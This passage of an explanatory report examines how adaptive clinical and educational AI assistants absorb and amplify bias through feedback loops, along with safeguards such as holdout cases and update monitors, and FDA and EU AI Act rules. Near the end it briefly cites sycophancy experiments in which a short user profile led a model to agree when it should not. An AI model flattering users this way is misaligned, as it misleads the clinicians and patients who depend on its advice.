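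Glickman and Sharot then had a new group of people work with this AI. On each trial, they answered first, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI. While working with it, they chose "more sad" in an average of 56.3% of their first answers, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer to the same question, so they had absorbed its bias rather than just copying its answers. People who worked with other people's answers showed no such increase.

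The AI exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. It reproduced a 3% bias when the researchers trained it on otherwise accurate labels, but classified every group as sad when they trained it on random labels with the same bias. An assistant may therefore exaggerate a shared habit most on tasks where experts disagree a lot, such as outlining a treatment area around invisible cells.

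In a separate task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate, and a biased one made them more biased. The two algorithms had about the same influence, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. An expert may therefore be a poor judge of whether an assistant has changed her judgement.

The medical evidence comes from simulated diagnosis. In three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people classified cases with help from an AI that made systematic errors, and they kept making the same errors when they no longer had its help. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that a warning reduced this inherited bias. These experiments were short and used artificial tasks, and a radiologist with 20 years of experience may be harder to sway than someone who has just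 learned the task. Glickman and Sharot showed that bias can pass from people to an AI and on to other people, but they did not retrain their AI on the second group's answers, so they did not test what happens when the loop repeats.

### What happens in real use

None of these studies followed a working clinical assistant as it learned from decisions it had influenced. The clearest real-world example that Adam and colleagues cite is the property website Zillow. An analysis by Malik found that Zillow's price estimates fed back into house prices and amplified errors. The Stanford course described earlier did retrain a model on choices that its own drafts had influenced, but the course ran for only five assignments, and its staff wrote many comments themselves, which gave the model fresh human text.

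Many developers avoid automatic retraining. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent in live health records that engineers revised after reading clinicians' comments. For instance, they changed its instructions so that it distinguished between patients, clinicians and relatives when attributing speech. Across the 107 comments, the share reporting errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December. This share doesn't measure how often the agent made errors, and it would also have fallen if clinicians had tired of reporting the same problem. Still, an engineer who reads a complaint can check whether it is right, whereas automatic training on accepted drafts includes no such check. But revising the agent this way is slow, and it misses mistakes that nobody notices.

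### Safeguards and what they cost

Hospitals often test a model in a "silent trial", in which it makes predictions that nobody sees. This can't reveal a feedback loop, because the predictions don't influence anyone. After introducing the AI, a hospital can instead keep deciding a random share of cases without it. Suppose a hospital with 10,000 cases a year does this for 5% of them, or 500 cases. If the assistant prevents four errors per 100 cases, leaving it out would result in 20 extra errors a year. The 500 cases would be enough to measure a 10% error rate to within about 2.6 points, so the hospital would notice a large rise in errors but could easily miss a small one.

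*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) examines a related problem with alerts that advise doctors against ordering a laboratory test. If doctors follow the alert, nobody learns what the test would have shown. Correcting for how often doctors ignore the alert is unreliable, because they may ignore it for reasons that aren't in the record. The proposed solution is to use the model's output and a random number to select the cases used to estimate the model's performance, so that the researchers know each case's chance of selection.

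Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see a prediction. No patient has to go without the AI, but recording the opinions takes time, so they recommend doing it only for a random sample of patients. However, Glickman and Sharot's results suggest that a clinician who has used a biased assistant for months may already share its bias when she gives her first opinion. For an independent comparison, the hospital needs outcomes that the advice could not have affected, or experts who have not used the assistant.

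Such experts are expensive. If three of them spend five minutes on each of 500 cases, the check takes 125 hours of their combined time, and they may still disagree. Biopsies and exam results are more objective, but they arrive late and only for some patients or pupils.

Developers can also leave cases that the AI has influenced out of the training data. In the intensive care simulation, the most effective method was to discard every case that the model had flagged as high risk. Methods that tried to pick out only the false labels did no better than chance on one of the other datasets. But discarding every flagged case also removes correctly labelled ones, including those of many of the sickest patients. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes labelling every record that AI has influenced and pausing retraining when the number of these records passes a limit.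 Records software may not hold the necessary information, a badly chosen limit would either stop useful updates or let errors build up, and clinicians may see the labels as surveillance. According to the paper, no known hospital system does this. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid recommending a similar system to track which patients a prediction has affected.

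Developers can check whether updates are helping by comparing the updated model with a frozen copy of the original. They have to compare the two on labels the assistant has not influenced, since decisions influenced by the new version will tend to favour it. Never updating the model is also risky, because it goes out of date. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes simulations of sudden changes, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, in which retrained models predicted sepsis better than static ones.

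### Small updates that can be undone

*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, published in September 2026, argues that an adaptive system should aim for changes it can reverse, not fast ones. It proposes testing each update on a protected set of cases that never changes. The penalty for an update is

λ × max(0, loss of updated model − loss of original model − ε),

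where ε is the decline that the designers will tolerate and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the original model is wrong on 8% of the protected cases and ε is 1 point. An update with 8.5% errors has no penalty, while one with 11% is penalised for the 2 points beyond the limit. It matters that the comparison is with the original. If each monthly update could be 1 point worse than the version before it, the system could lose 12 points in a year without ever breaking the rule.

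A separate monitor with fixed settings decides whether to keep each update. Its designers calibrate it on other cases, and it must not learn from the correction it is judging. If it rejects an update, the system restores its previous state and either asks the clinician another question or passes her the case for full review. Developers should report how often the system undoes updates, because if it never does, either the learning rule makes no bad updates or the monitor fails to catch them.

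By default, a correction affects only the current case. If one clinician makes the same correction repeatedly, the system may store it in her personal profile, but under the rule described earlier, the advice others see changes only if several readers independently agree. Learning is therefore slow where there are few readers, and readers' agreement is weak evidence if they have all used the same biased assistant. The paper does not test the whole design.

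Going back to an earlier version of the assistant doesn't undo all the effects of a bad one. The next version will learn the same errors again unless the developer also removes what the bad version added to the training data. Users will also have formed habits around the version being replaced, as with any update.

### What US rules require

In the United States, a company that changes the AI in a medical device may need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the agency approve planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". A company that follows its approved plan can make those changes without a new submission.

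The FDA's guidance on AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, asks companies for a three-part plan for changing a device. The first part describes the specific changes the company intends to make. The second explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed beforehand and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The changes should keep the device within its intended use, so a company can't get approval for open-ended learning.

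A plan could include most of the safeguards above, but its value depends on where the company gets the answers it treats as correct. If the company retrains and tests its model on diagnoses that the model influenced, the model can meet every criterion while getting worse. FDA reviewers can ask how the company will establish the correct answers in new data, and for an adaptive assistant, that method may be the most important part of the plan.

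Many assistants fall outside these rules. US law excludes software that advises clinicians if it doesn't analyse medical images, lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, and meets certain other conditions. A scribe that only drafts notes may not count as a medical device, and the FDA has no authority over software that helps teachers mark essays.

### What the EU requires, and when

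Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias. Article 72 requires monitoring after release, which *ReclAIm* (2025), a prototype for detecting and correcting declining performance in medical imaging AI, cites in explaining its purpose. Under Article 43, changes that the developer set out in the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification, which resembles the American approach.

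These duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring and AI safety components for robot-assisted surgery as examples. AI that is itself a medical device also counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it. In education, the category includes systems that evaluate what students have learned. A tool that grades essays clearly qualifies, but one that only polishes a teacher's finished comment may not.

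None of these high-risk duties applies yet in December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems such as exam scoring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, delayed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers education.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools | In force since February 2025 |
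| Most other rules of the Act | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, including education | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others for high-risk systems are still being developed. Existing medical device law applies in the meantime.

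The ban on emotion recognition already limits how an assistant can adapt. A school could not lawfully use an assistant that inferred a teacher's frustration from her face or voice, except for medical or safety purposes.

The new duties may take longer to apply to older systems. The original Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market until their design changed significantly, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies this grace period. If ordinary learning doesn't count as a significant design change, a grading assistant launched in 2027 could learn for years from decisions it has influenced without having to meet Article 15.

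### Do the rules reach a separate assistant for each user?

On paper, existing rules can cover assistants that adapt to individual users. The FDA's guidance distinguishes changes that are the same on every device from "local" changes that differ, for example, by clinic or patient. An assistant that adapts to each doctor seems to fit the second kind. Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to any high-risk system that keeps learning, whether it learns from one person or thousands.

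Testing is harder when each clinician's assistant updates separately. If 500 clinicians each have an assistant that updates monthly, the company releases 6,000 versions a year. It can't run a clinical study of each, so it would have to get approval for the procedure that produces and checks them. If one update in 100 is harmful and the automatic check catches 90% of those, six harmful versions would still reach clinicians every year. Each would affect only one doctor's patients and barely change the company's overall figures. Each doctor may also see too few cases for anyone to measure her version's accuracy.

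It is less clear whether the rules cover an assistant that learns without retraining. Such an assistant might keep a written profile of the doctor and add it to each request, so that its advice changes while the model stays the same. The sycophancy experiments showed that a one-paragraph profile can be enough to make a model agree when it shouldn't. A regulator who looked only for changes to the model would miss the effect of the profile, so a change plan ought to include the profile as part of the system and require tests of the advice with it in place.

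Adapting to individuals could also bring more assistants under the EU rules. The Act exempts some systems in its listed areas if they do only minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people. An assistant that records a teacher's mistakes to predict her next one is arguably profiling her. If her school used that record to judge her performance, the assistant would come under the Act's separate high-risk category for managing workers.
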